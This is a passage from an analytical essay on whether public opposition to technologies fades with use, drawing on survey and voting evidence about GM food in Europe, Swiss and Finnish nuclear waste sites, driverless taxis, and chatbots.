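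About 23 percent of the 3,275 customers bought at least one modified loaf, according to *Do Political Attitudes Affect Consumer Choice?*, a second paper on the experiment. The share was 20 percent when modified bread cost as much as organic bread, and 27 percent when it was 30 percent cheaper than conventional bread. Price therefore made only a modest difference, and some people may have bought the modified bread out of curiosity. Customers' purchases were not clearly related to how they had voted on modified crops three years earlier.

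Swissinfo's *Genetically-modified plants* cited Swiss research as showing that three quarters of consumers would refuse bread with modified ingredients. If that figure comes from these stalls, where 77 percent bought no modified bread, it is misleading, because someone who buys organic bread has not necessarily refused modified bread.

### Buying without noticing

Several other studies found that Europeans bought modified food in ordinary shops. King's College London's *Do European consumers buy GM foods?* (2008) compared what shoppers in ten countries bought, as recorded by barcode, with what they said about it. Most shoppers did not avoid products labelled as modified, which were mainly cooking oils. The project concluded that Europeans buy modified food "when offered the opportunity". Its participants included the industry association EuropaBio and the European consumers' organisation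 BEUC.

The same project found that a third of the shoppers were wrong about whether they had bought modified products, and another third did not know. A purchase reveals a preference only if the buyer knows what the product is, so these sales are poor evidence that people accept modified food.

An earlier experiment in Grenoble, with chocolate bars, supports this. The trade news site Just Food reports that participants mostly failed to notice the modified ingredient on the label. Its backers ranged from the seed company Monsanto to Greenpeace, according to CORDIS's *Are European consumers really bothered about GM foods?*

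### Switzerland's moratorium since 2005

On 27 November 2005, 55.7 percent of Swiss voters, including a majority in every canton, approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops. Parliament has extended it several times. In 2021 the lower house voted for another extension by 144 to 27, according to GMWatch's *Switzerland extends its GMO moratorium, explicitly covering gene-edited GM plants* (2021). In June 2025 parliament extended it again, to the end of 2030, according to the Swiss Expert Committee for Biosafety's *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*. Field trials and the sale of approved modified food are still legal.

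Only the first of these decisions shows directly what voters wanted. But opponents of an extension could have forced a national vote by collecting 50,000 signatures, and no such vote took place. Bluewin's *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years* reports that the latest extension was also meant to give the government time to write new rules for plants bred with newer techniques. Albert Rösti, the minister responsible, gave the further reason that the older kind of modification "has not delivered what was promised", as quoted in Wild beim Wild's *Extension of the moratorium on genetic engineering*.

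The Swiss government's draft Breeding Technologies Act would allow plants made with newer techniques if they pass an environmental risk assessment and consumers can recognise the products, according to naturalsciences.ch. In February 2026 campaigners moved closer to another national vote through a popular initiative for strict rules on such food. The industry association scienceindustries complains in *Following the adoption of EU rules on new breeding methods* (2026) that Switzerland now has the most restrictive rules in Europe.

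### The European Union relaxes its rules for gene-edited plants

The European Union (EU) approved no new modified crops between 1998 and 2004. Since 2004 it has required a label on food if more than 0.9 percent of any ingredient is modified. Since 2015 it has let member states ban the growing of modified crops that it has approved, and more than half have done so. European farmers still import large amounts of modified soya for animal feed, and meat, milk and eggs from those animals need no label.

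In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that these laws also cover gene editing, in which scientists alter a plant's own DNA at a chosen point, often without adding a gene from another species. The European Commission proposed looser rules in 2023. Negotiators agreed on a text in December 2025, and the member states approved it in April 2026 and the European Parliament on 17 June, according to DFG's *New Breeding Techniques for Plants* (2026).

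The regulation covers plants made with "new genomic techniques", which include gene editing, and divides them into two categories. Category 1 plants have changes that could also arise naturally or through conventional breeding, and the law will treat them much like ordinary crops, as Lithuania's Ministry of Environment explains in *European Parliament adopts new rules on genomic techniques* (2026). Food made from them will not need a label, although the seed will. Category 2 plants are all the others made with these techniques, and they face stricter rules. Member states may ban farmers from growing category 2 plants, and organic farmers may not use either category, according to ISAAA's *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture*. The rules apply two years after the regulation enters into force, which will be mid-2028 at the earliest. Crops with genes from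 unrelated species remain under the older laws.

Personal benefit cannot explain this change, because European shoppers have had almost no chance to buy gene-edited food. The new law makes a distinction similar to one the public had already drawn. In the 2010 Eurobarometer, 55 percent of respondents supported giving apples genes from the same or a closely related species, but only 33 percent supported using genes from unrelated species. The questions were not about gene editing, but the answers suggest that many Europeans object less to altering a plant than to mixing unrelated species.

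### Why Europeans resisted the food

The usual explanation is that modified crops benefited farmers and seed companies but not shoppers. A farmer who plants insect-resistant maize may spend less on pesticide, and the company charges more for the seed, but the shopper gets food that looks, tastes and costs much the same. Gaskell calls usefulness the "Achilles heel" of the early products. Rowe and Watermeyer, who reviewed research on public attitudes for Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics, found that people who see a benefit are consistently more likely to accept the food. In the 2005 Eurobarometer, 51 percent said they would buy modified food if it contained fewer pesticide residues, and 36 percent said they would if it was cheaper.

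This explains part of the contrast with medicine, but people can see that a technology is useful without benefiting from it themselves. Most Europeans who supported engineered medicines did not have diabetes. They may have approved because the drugs helped people who were ill.

Gaskell and colleagues found that Americans considered modified food much more beneficial and less risky than Europeans did, although Americans ate the same crops and gained no more from them. Canadians had also been eating the food for years, but their views were similar to Europeans'. So people did not always oppose the food when it brought them no benefit, or approve of it after eating it for years. However, neither country required a label at the time, so many people may not have known they were eating it.

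One British product combined a clear label with an obvious benefit. From 1996 the supermarkets Sainsbury's and Safeway sold purée made from modified tomatoes in larger tins than ordinary purée, for the same price. It sold well for two years. In August 1998 the scientist Arpad Pusztai said on television that modified potatoes had harmed rats in his laboratory. The Royal Society later judged the research flawed, but many shoppers began to doubt that the purée was safe and stopped buying it, and the supermarkets dropped it in 1999.

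Safety was also the main concern in the 2010 Eurobarometer, ahead of the lack of benefits. In March 1996 the British government admitted that BSE, a brain disease of cattle, had probably spread to people through beef, after assuring people for years that beef was safe. Modified soya reached Europe later that year. According to the European Commission's report, BSE, contaminated blood and other failures of regulation caused a crisis of confidence in the 1990s.

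Distrust better explains how the opposition began than why it lasted. Trust in scientists and industry had improved considerably by 2005, but support for modified food was lower still in 2010. Most Europeans also continued to support engineered medicines after the contaminated blood scandal, even though that scandal involved medicine.

Retailers then took most modified food off the shelves. Greenpeace's *No market for GM labelled food in Europe* (2005) gathers statements by supermarkets and food companies on avoiding modified ingredients, and lists firms such as Coca-Cola, Danone, Heinz and Unilever. Greenpeace was campaigning for this result, but the Swiss and King's College studies also found that retailers decided whether shoppers had a choice. Their decisions help explain why public hostility lasted, because few Europeans could knowingly try the food and find out whether they liked it.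 They cannot explain how the hostility began, because retailers were reacting to it and to pressure from campaigners.

The label also made modified ingredients easy to avoid. European law does not require a label for cheese made with chymosin, an enzyme that curdles milk, even when the chymosin comes from modified microbes. Cheesemakers have used it for decades with little protest from consumers.

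## Paying a Swiss village to accept nuclear waste

Genetically modified food offered European shoppers little, but they could choose not to buy it. People who live near a nuclear waste repository cannot avoid it, and they share its benefits with everyone who uses the electricity. Governments and companies often offer to compensate them with money. A survey in the Swiss village of Wolfenschiessen became famous because such an offer seemed to halve the number of people who would accept the waste.

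Wolfenschiessen is a village of about 2,000 people in Nidwalden, a small canton in the foothills of the Alps. In June 1993 Nagra, the company that Swiss nuclear waste producers had set up for its disposal, chose the nearby Wellenberg mountain as a site for low- and intermediate-level waste. Such waste is less radioactive than spent fuel, but it can remain dangerous for hundreds of years.

### What the villagers told two economists

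Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee interviewed 305 residents in 1993 and published the results in *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997). They first asked people whether they would accept the nuclear waste repository, without mentioning money, and 50.8 percent said yes. They then asked the same people to suppose that parliament had decided to pay every resident a yearly sum for hosting it, and acceptance fell to 24.6 percent.

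The sum was 2,500, 5,000 or 7,500 Swiss francs per person a year, and its size made no difference. When someone refused, the interviewer raised the offer, in some cases to 10,000 francs (about $8,700 at the time), but only one person changed their mind. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) reports that the economists found a smaller drop in support, from 41.0 to 27.4 percent, in a second survey of 206 people.

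All of these answers were hypothetical, so people could sound public-spirited by saying yes to the first question and incorruptible by saying no to the second, without facing any consequences. Asking the same question twice may also have led some people to reconsider the repository itself.

### Duty, danger and bribery

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee argue that the payment displaced a sense of civic duty. Many villagers thought the waste had to go somewhere and they should do their part. Once they were offered money, the decision looked like a sale, and they no longer felt obliged to agree. Economists call this motivation crowding-out.

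A simple model shows how a payment could do worse than no payment. Let *B* be the burden that a resident expects from the repository, *D* the strength of their sense of duty and *m* the payment, all in francs a year. Without money, they accept if *D* ≥ *B*. If the payment simply adds to duty, they accept if *D* + *m* ≥ *B*, so money can only help. If it replaces duty, they accept only if

$$m \ge B$$

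For example, a resident who put the burden of the waste at 6,000 francs and the value of doing their duty at 7,000 would accept it without payment. If being paid removed the sense of duty, the same resident would refuse 5,000 francs but accept 7,500. Larger offers should therefore persuade some people who refused smaller ones, but in the survey they persuaded only one. Either nearly everyone who refused put the burden above the highest offer they heard, or many would not give their consent in exchange for any amount of money.

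The payment may also have made the repository seem more dangerous, since companies rarely pay people to accept something harmless. When Frey and Oberholzer-Gee asked about this, only about 7 percent of respondents saw a link between the size of the payment and the level of risk. This is evidence against that explanation, although people do not always know why an offer put them off.

Or the villagers may have felt that they were being bribed. Michael O'Hare, a public policy professor at Berkeley who has long studied such disputes, thinks that cash makes people uncomfortable because they see the decision as a moral one. He writes that an offer can sound like "How much do we have to pay you to give your children cancer?" (quoted in The Dish's *Negotiating With NIMBY*, 2013). That question combines the bribe with the danger, and the villagers may not have separated them either.

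### Other tests of payment

*Does financial compensation increase the acceptance of power lines?* reports that in a large German experiment, offering money to individuals lowered acceptance, while offering it to their community had no effect. The paper suggests that the money either displaced people's willingness to help or alerted them to possible harm. If alarm about harm were the whole explanation, community payments would probably have lowered acceptance too, so the result fits somewhat better with the idea that the money displaced a sense of duty or looked like a bribe.

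Evidence on whether compensation reduces opposition to nuclear waste sites is mixed. Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues (1990), in *Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada*, surveyed 1,001 Nevadans about the repository the American government planned at Yucca Mountain. Compensation neither significantly reduced opposition nor clearly increased it. People's answers depended more on how serious they thought the risk to future generations was and whether they trusted the Department of Energy to run the site safely. *Incentives and the Siting of Radioactive Waste Facilities* describes limited evidence from a 1980 survey in rural Wisconsin that incentives could raise support.

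A more recent randomised experiment also supports payment. In *Nuclear Waste in My Backyard*, Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues (2022) tested a local referendum combined with economic incentives and concluded that this could overcome local resistance. They also found that people were less willing to accept nuclear power if it meant a repository nearby. They interpret this partly as free-riding, or wanting the electricity while someone else lives with the waste.

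*Fair siting procedures* (Frey and Oberholzer-Gee, 1996), published before their Wolfenschiessen study, reported that willingness to accept a repository depended largely on the economic effects people expected and on how they judged the risk. People can welcome jobs and lower taxes but still object to a cash payment.

### The village voted yes and the canton voted no

Accounts of the survey often leave out that Wolfenschiessen voted in favor of the repository. In 1994 Nagra, the village and the canton signed an agreement that would have paid the village 3.5 million francs a year for 40 years, according to Année politique suisse, a chronicle of Swiss politics. The villagers approved it that June. A paper by Nagra, *Swiss underground L/ILW repository at Wellenberg*, says that 63 percent voted to host the company that would build and run the repository.

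Only a quarter of villagers had said in the survey that they would accept the repository with a payment attached, but most then did. Low turnout cannot explain the difference, because 89.5 percent of the village's voters took part in the cantonal vote a year later, and 55.3 percent of them were in favour. As Andreessen would predict, people were more accepting when they voted than when they were interviewed.

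The form of the payment may explain some of this. The survey offered money to each resident, while the real agreement paid the municipality about 1,750 francs per resident a year, less than the smallest offer in the survey. Wolfenschiessen had low tax revenue and the highest tax rate in the canton, so the money could have paid for services or tax cuts. But the villagers never voted on a repository without compensation, so it is impossible to say whether the money won or lost votes.

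The village could not decide alone, because the canton of Nidwalden controlled permits for underground construction. The agreement also promised the canton's electricity company free power worth about 3.5 million francs a year, or roughly 90 francs per resident of the canton. On 25 June 1995, 52.5 percent of the canton's voters rejected the repository.

Nagra and the cantonal government then revised the plan. They asked only for permission to dig an exploratory tunnel, promised that engineers would be able to retrieve the waste, appointed independent experts and offered money to every municipality in the canton. In September 2002, 57.5 percent voted no. Nuclear Engineering International notes that many had expected this smaller project to have a better chance.

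*Technical safety vs. public involvement?* (2010), a case study of the dispute, suggests why the changes failed. Dallenwil, the village next to Wolfenschiessen, would have faced construction traffic and noise, but in the first round Nagra offered it no money and hardly consulted it. In 2002, 62.9 percent of its voters still said no despite an offer of compensation. Many people in the canton also resented having to vote again on something they had already rejected.

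The researchers surveyed 532 people in the canton in 2007. Only 6 percent of those who had voted no in 1995 said they had switched to yes in 2002, and 3 percent had gone the other way. Those answers imply a small net shift towards yes, but the actual vote moved five points towards no. Some respondents must have misremembered, or different people voted in the two years, or the people surveyed differed from those who voted. Still, there is little sign that the revised offer persuaded opponents.

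Nidwalden voted again in February 2011, shortly before the Fukushima nuclear accident. Nearly 80 percent opposed a repository at Wellenberg, according to World Nuclear News' *Local voters in favour of new Swiss plant*. The three votes were on different proposals, so they don't meet the second of the four tests, which requires the same question each time. But a majority was opposed from the start, and it grew over 16 years.

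By 2011 the canton's vote was no longer binding. After Nidwalden's voters kept the waste out of Wellenberg in 2002, Nagra's president, Hans Issler, told Swissinfo that he hoped parliament would abolish the cantonal veto. Swissinfo's *Swiss fail to find a place for nuclear waste* says the industry was upset that a canton with 28,000 eligible voters could decide for the whole country. Parliament did abolish the veto, though opponents of a future site can still call for a national referendum.

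### The repository planned at Stadel

In 2022 Nagra chose Nördlich Lägern, an area north-west of Zurich and close to the German border, for a repository that would also take highly radioactive waste. It applied for a general licence in late 2024 and plans to put the entrance in the municipality of Stadel, according to Bundesamt für Energie's *Informationsveranstaltung mit Bundesrat Rösti zum geologischen Tiefenlager* (2026), an invitation from the Swiss energy office to a public meeting.

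The government still expects the region to receive money, but it describes the payment differently. The Bundesamt für Energie distinguishes compensation for proven damage from a payment made solely for the region's help with a national task. That wording presents the money as thanks for doing a duty, so it might not displace residents' sense of obligation. A Swiss government report, Bundesrat (2015), says the waste producers had planned for about 800 million francs in such payments. Talks with the municipalities had begun by November 2024, according to Bluewin's *Initial talks on compensation for repository in Stadel ZH underway* (2024).

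Residents do not seem offended by the idea of payment. In a survey commissioned by Nagra, 64 percent of people in the region agreed that the host region should receive a reward, as long as it was not excessive. gfs.bern's *Proposed deep repository for radioactive waste currently enjoys majority acceptance* (2024) also reports that majorities in the region and nationally were willing to accept a repository in their own area. Nagra has an obvious interest in these results, and people who think the region deserves a reward would not necessarily accept the waste because of it. *Atommüll-Endlager* (Hagen, 2026) reports that protesters stood along the road when the energy minister, Albert Rösti, visited in September 2026.

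### Why Eurajoki accepted a repository

In October 2026 Finland granted an operating licence for a repository for spent nuclear fuel, which it says is the first in the world (Pejakovic 2026, *Finnische Regierung gibt grünes Licht für Atommüll-Endlager*). The repository lies deep in the bedrock at Olkiluoto, in the municipality of Eurajoki on the west coast. In 2023 the mayors of Stadel and two neighbouring municipalities travelled to Finland to see how communities there live with the project (Nagra 2024).

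Finnish law gives the host municipality a veto, so Eurajoki could have refused the repository. Its council voted 20 to 7 in favour in January 2000, and the national parliament approved the project the following year with three votes against. Residents could therefore see the repository as something their representatives had agreed to. But Nidwalden also had a veto and used it twice, so a veto alone does not make people accept a repository.

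Existing jobs probably mattered more. Eurajoki had hosted a nuclear power station since the late 1970s, and many local families depended on it for work. The municipality also received a great deal of property tax from the plant. Spent fuel was already stored there, and a 1994 law barred Finland's power companies from sending it abroad. So residents were choosing between waste on the surface and waste deep underground, whereas the people of Wolfenschiessen were deciding whether to have any at all.

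Comparing the four municipalities that Finland considered for its repository in the late 1990s is more useful than comparing Finland with Switzerland, because all four had the same veto, the same national regulator and the same company, Posiva, investigating the rock. About six in ten residents would have accepted the repository in Eurajoki and Loviisa, which had nuclear power stations, while most residents were opposed in Kuhmo and Äänekoski, which had none. Finns generally trust their nuclear regulator, which probably helped the project nationally, but this trust cannot easily explain why the four municipalities differed.

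The people who had lived with the industry and earned money from it were the most willing to take its waste, which gives some support to the claim that opposition fades once people benefit. Eurajoki's council had opposed final disposal in the municipality until the mid-1990s. But some of the difference may arise because people who dislike nuclear power are less likely to move to a nuclear town for work.

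Eurajoki also received new benefits. Under a 1999 agreement, Posiva leased an old manor house from Eurajoki and lent the municipality money for a new home for elderly people. As in Wolfenschiessen, the money went to the community rather than to individual residents.

### A payment and a useful product

The money offered to Wolfenschiessen was unrelated to what a nuclear waste repository does. It came with a request for consent, and the villagers had to work out why anyone was offering it. The benefit of insulin, by contrast, comes from the drug itself, so a patient has no reason to see it as a bribe.

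The villagers were also deciding for other people. A shopper who buys a genetically modified loaf accepts a personal risk, and other shoppers can choose a different loaf. A villager who votes for a repository accepts the risk on behalf of neighbours, children and people not yet born. That villager may feel entitled to take a chance personally but not to take money for exposing others to it. A data centre whose owner offers the town money is therefore a closer parallel in AI than a chatbot that helps the person using it.

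## Self-driving taxis

Driverless taxis are a better test of whether use reduces opposition, because anyone in a city that has them can try one for the price of a fare and never take another. The people of Wolfenschiessen could not try out a repository and then have it removed. Driverless taxis also run on AI. The largest American operator is Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet.

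### Fear of riding since 2016

AAA, the American motorists' association, has regularly surveyed drivers about self-driving cars since 2016. In recent years, drivers could say they would trust such a car, would be afraid to ride in one, or were unsure. The table gives the share who were afraid. Most of the figures come from Automotive Fleet's *75% of U.S. Drivers Fear Self-Driving Cars* (2016), Fortune (2017), Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018), Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars*, and F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025).

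| Early 2016 | Early 2017 | Late 2017 | Spring 2018 | Early 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 78% | 63% | 73% | 71% | 55% | 68% | 66% | 61% |

Fear of self-driving cars fell by 15 points during 2017, when almost nobody could ride in one. It was 6 points higher in 2025 than in 2022, although driverless taxis had spread to more cities. The drop from 2024 to 2025 may be due to chance. Kelley Blue Book's *Survey* gives a margin of error of 4.4 points for AAA's 2025 interviews with 888 people, and the difference between two surveys of that size has a margin of about 6 points.

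People who are afraid to ride in self-driving cars do not necessarily say they oppose them. Someone afraid to ride may still be glad that a blind neighbour can use the cars. Some frightened people might even ride, since AAA Idaho reports that only 53 percent of drivers in the 2025 survey ruled out taking a robotaxi. Pew found in 2021 that disapproval was common but short of a majority, with 44 percent saying widespread use of driverless cars would be bad for society, 26 percent saying it would be good and most of the rest unsure.

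The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety has asked a separate set of questions in the same words for years. Its *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) reports that drivers became less comfortable over that period with the idea of a fully self-driving taxi and more comfortable with self-driving trains.

The foundation also happened to survey 316 drivers both in 2019 or 2020 and in 2024 or 2025. Each time it asked how much automation they would be most comfortable with in their own car. Weighted by people's first answers, its published results show that about 35 percent moved towards less automation and 23 percent towards more. Many who first chose either extreme moved to the middle, as happens whenever people answer a little haphazardly, and the group did not represent the country. Still, the same people were, on balance, comfortable with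 less automation several years later.

### More rides, same doubts

Waymo was carrying passengers in 14 cities by September 2026, after it began opening its service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Amazon's Zoox and Tesla have started smaller services. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that September, its busiest month there, according to the state regulator's data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

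Americans' confidence in self-driving vehicles has barely risen. The market research firm JD Power scores their comfort with the vehicles on a 100-point scale, and the score was 37 in 2023, 39 in 2024 and 39 in April 2026. People did learn more about the vehicles between 2024 and 2026, when the share who could correctly identify full automation rose from 43 to 58 percent, according to JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026). If unfamiliarity were the main obstacle, confidence should have risen as well.

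The surveys and the ride counts do not conflict, although someone following Andreessen's rule would consider only the rides. Most people say they would rather not ride, and most have not ridden. California's total is about 357,000 rides a week in a state of 39 million people, so even if every ride had a different passenger, fewer than 1 in 100 Californians rode in a given week. Nationally, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026) reports that 71 percent of people in a February 2026 Pew survey said they would be uncomfortable riding in one.

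Other surveys found a somewhat higher share of people who have ridden, with 7 percent in an Arizona State University survey and about 10 percent in a Gallup poll reported by Gizmodo. Some respondents may be counting a trip in a friend's Tesla.

Few people in Los Angeles use driverless taxis, even though the cars are common there. Waymo opened to everyone in the city in late 2024. In a county survey in spring 2026, 5 percent of residents had used a driverless taxi in the past year, compared with 28 percent who had used Uber or Lyft, according to USC Schaeffer's *Rise of the Machines*. Only 9 percent rated the driverless cars safe from accidents, the lowest figure for any form of transport, though Uber and Lyft were close, at 12 percent.

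The same survey found one clear personal benefit for women: 21 percent considered driverless taxis safe from harassment or crime, compared with 13 percent for taxis with a driver. Men saw almost no difference. So a woman in Los Angeles can reasonably prefer a driverless taxi late at night even if she thinks it is more likely to crash.

### Why riders like the cars more

People who have ridden in driverless cars are far more positive about them than people who have not. In the Pew survey, 40 percent of riders said they would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5 percent of everyone else. In *America meets the self-driving car*, an Arizona State survey of 8,567 adults conducted in February and March 2026, Batur and Pendyala found that 72 percent of riders would feel comfortable riding alone, compared with 21 percent of non-riders.

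It is tempting to read these gaps as the effect of a ride. The trouble is selection, since people who already trusted the cars were more likely to get into one. Suppose that riding changed nobody's mind at all. Of every 1,000 adults in the Arizona State survey, about 70 had ridden, and 50 of those were comfortable. Of the 930 who had not, about 195 were comfortable. The whole gap would then appear if

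$$\frac{50}{50+195} \approx 20\% \quad\text{of comfortable people had ridden, and}\quad \frac{20}{20+735} \approx 2.6\% \quad\text{of the rest.}$$

For selection to explain the gap in comfort between riders and non-riders, people who were already comfortable with the cars must have been about eight times as likely to ride as others. Differences of this size are common in the same data. People with graduate degrees were nearly six times as likely to have ridden as those with some college education, and people aged 25 to 44 were more than ten times as likely as those over 65. People with graduate degrees and younger adults were also more comfortable with the cars in general. Selection could therefore account for most of the gap, although a smooth ride probably also makes people more comfortable.

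JD Power (2024) found confidence in riding at 76 percent among people who had taken a robotaxi, 34 percent among people who lived in a city with robotaxis but had not taken one, and 20 percent among the general public. Riding cannot explain the 14-point gap between residents who had not taken a robotaxi and the general public. The gap may come from seeing the cars drive well in traffic, or from living in places like San Francisco and Phoenix, where people were keener on the technology to begin with. A survey reported by InsideEVs found the same pattern among parents, with about 30 percent of those in areas with Waymo willing to let their children ride in a robotaxi, compared with 12 percent elsewhere.

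The firm's 2023 study asked riders, whom it described as "new-tech adopters", directly about their trust. According to CBT News, 51 percent said they had trusted the technology highly before the ride and still did. Another 47 percent said they had gained trust during the ride, J.D. Power reported. This is the best sign here that riding itself increases trust. But people don't reliably remember what they used to think, and even those who gained trust had been willing to ride. To find out how a ride affects someone who would not choose one, researchers would have to offer rides at random to a cross-section of the public and measure everyone's views before and after.

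People who have ridden in self-driving taxis have had at most a small effect on national opinion so far. If riding caused the entire gap between riders and other Americans in Pew's figures, it would have raised the share of Americans who are very comfortable with riding in one from 5 percent to 7 percent.

### San Francisco came round

The strongest evidence that opposition fades comes from San Francisco. GrowSF, a local political group that favours the cars, asked voters whether they supported "allowing fully autonomous, driverless vehicles to operate on San Francisco roads" and carry passengers. In September 2023, 44 percent were in favour and 51 percent opposed. By July 2025, according to GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025), 67 percent were in favour and 29 percent opposed, and strong opposition had fallen from 35 to 16 percent.

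This comes close to meeting the first two of the four tests. A bare majority was opposed, and the same question got very different answers 22 months later. The question was also about what the city should allow, not just whether the respondent would ride. GrowSF wanted this result, but a professional polling firm interviewed 802 voters for it in 2025, and the change is much too large to be sampling error.

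The *San Francisco Chronicle* found much the same when it polled 1,077 registered voters in spring 2026. According to *Mass Transit*, 42 percent called self-driving cars a good thing, 18 percent were negative and 39 percent had mixed feelings. Support looked weaker because the poll offered a middle answer, but supporters outnumbered opponents by 2.3 to 1 in both polls.

The cause of the change is harder to determine. When GrowSF asked supporters for their reasons, 30 percent said the cars drive more safely than people, which anyone could conclude from watching them on the street. Another 18 percent called the service dependable or efficient and 9 percent called it convenient, which sound like personal benefits. Sixteen percent said it was safer than ride-hailing, which could reflect either personal benefit or observation. The published figures do not separate voters who had ridden from those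 who hadn't, so the third test remains unresolved.

The first poll was also taken when San Franciscans were unusually unhappy with driverless cars. In August 2023 California's regulator allowed Waymo and its rival Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to run paid driverless services throughout the city. The Japan Times (2023) reports that during that summer a group of driverless cars froze and blocked traffic on a concert night, one car got stuck in wet cement, and another collided with a fire engine. It also reports that a concert audience booed when the host thanked Waymo for its sponsorship. Some of the later rise may be recovery from that low point.

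### What accidents did to opinion

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The share of drivers afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63 percent a few months before the crash to 73 percent after it, and was still 71 percent at the start of 2019. The effect seems to have lasted for at least most of a year, but it was gone by 2022.

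On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting what had happened. General Motors, Cruise's parent company, gave up on robotaxis the following year.

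AAA's surveys show no jump in fear of self-driving cars after the October 2023 accident. The share of US drivers who were afraid went from 68 percent in 2023 to 66 percent in 2024. The large rise came between 2022 and 2023, before the accident. In San Francisco, where the accident should have mattered most, support was 23 points higher in July 2025 than just before the accident, so any drop had been reversed within 21 months.

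Public support probably recovered partly because Cruise was gone. Even GrowSF says in *Everybody loves Waymo* (2025) that incidents, particularly those involving Cruise, had fed the city's scepticism. Voters in 2025 were judging a service that the state had already restrained by removing the operator with the worst record, just as Britons who approve of IVF are judging a licensed one.

Waymo has had failures of its own since then. In December 2025 a power cut disabled traffic lights in San Francisco, and hundreds of its cars stopped in the middle of junctions. In 2026 it recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles after one drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio and a creek swept it away. Waymo cars have also driven past school buses that had stopped with their signs out. The *Chronicle* poll, taken months after the power cut, suggests that San Franciscans forgave the company fairly quickly, or at least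 that Waymo lost few supporters over it. Nationally, YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* found in 2026 that Americans' impression of the company had worsened while more of them were willing to consider using it, an example of the attitude–behaviour gap within a single year.

### Drivers, cities and states

A pleasant ride can reassure passengers that the car stops at red lights, but not that taxi drivers will keep their jobs. In Pew's 2021 survey, 85 percent of Americans expected widespread use of driverless cars to lead to job losses, according to The Star's *Robotaxis could see ‘public backlash’ amid job loss fears, study says* (2026). A more successful service strengthens this objection because it threatens more jobs.

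San Diego's transit board tried to slow Waymo down by filing a formal protest with the state of California, which controls the permits. Waymo opened its San Diego service anyway, and its *From the road* (2026) announced that anyone there could order a ride from 14 October 2026. Passengers benefit, including older people who no longer drive, but the transit agency may lose fares and ride-hailing drivers may lose work.

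Opinion in San Francisco has softened, but the dispute continues. In 2025 Mayor Daniel Lurie let self-driving taxis onto Market Street, the main downtown route, which had been closed to most private traffic, and presented this as help for struggling businesses. That November Jackie Fielder, a member of the city's governing board, held a rally against robotaxis with the backing of the Teamsters, a union that represents many drivers, according to GrowSF. Riders get a convenient trip, but other road users have to share the streets with the cars even when they are empty, and Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars carry no passenger for nearly half the miles they drive in California.

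In Boston, where Waymo had been mapping the streets, city councillors proposed an ordinance in 2025 that would require a human safety operator in every driverless vehicle. The Teamsters supported it there too. The rule would protect jobs by removing most of the savings that make the business worthwhile, which would hurt Waymo and the Bostonians who would have used the service. Most of those Bostonians have never had the chance to try it, so they know less than drivers do about what they might lose.

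New York City gave Waymo a permit in August 2025 to test a few cars with a specialist at the wheel. In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing commercial driverless taxis elsewhere in the state. Taxi drivers' groups feared the city would be next, and Hochul dropped the plan in February because it lacked support in the legislature. People without a car in Buffalo or Rochester, who might have gained most from the plan, were much less organised than the drivers.

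Texas early on barred its cities from regulating driverless cars at all. In 2025 its legislators required companies to get state authorisation before running cars with nobody inside. Ardary (2026), in *Poll*, reports that Texans support self-driving vehicles but want stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies.

Riders also appear to want communities to have a say in how the technology is used. In the Arizona State survey, three in four Americans agreed that communities should have a say in how AI is used in transport, and as many wanted to be able to take manual control of a self-driving car. Supporting a community say is easy and doesn't commit anyone to a particular law. But riders were just as likely as non-riders to support it, even though they were about three times as likely to trust the technology and to want public money spent on it.

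## Chatbots: what surveys said and what people did

Too few Americans have ridden in a driverless taxi for riders to have changed national opinion much. Far more have used chatbots, programs such as ChatGPT and Gemini that reply to written or spoken requests. If benefiting from a technology reduces opposition to it, national polls should show this by now. Researchers can also test the polls by comparing what people say about AI with records of how many use it.

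### Use and worry rose together

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,397 American adults by telephone from 19 to 23 March 2026. Fifty-one percent had used AI tools to research something they were curious about, up from 37 percent in April 2025. Over the same period, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44 to 55 percent.

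Quinnipiac University asked the question about harm in the same words in both polls, and the 11-point rise in the share expecting more harm than good is too large to be sampling error. Most of the rise seems to have come from people who had been undecided. The share with no opinion fell by 7 points, while the share expecting more good than harm fell by only 4. The rise in use is a little less certain, because the list of activities changed between polls and fewer people left the question unanswered in 2026.

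Many of the people worried about AI must have used it. Twenty-seven percent of adults volunteered that they had never used AI tools and 4 percent gave no answer, which leaves 69 percent who had. Fifty-five percent expected AI to do more harm than good, so at least 24 percent of adults (69 + 55 − 100) had used it and also expected this. That is about a third of users, and the true share is probably higher. Only 21 percent of adults trusted AI's information most or almost all of the time, so at least 30 percent had used it for research without that level of trust.

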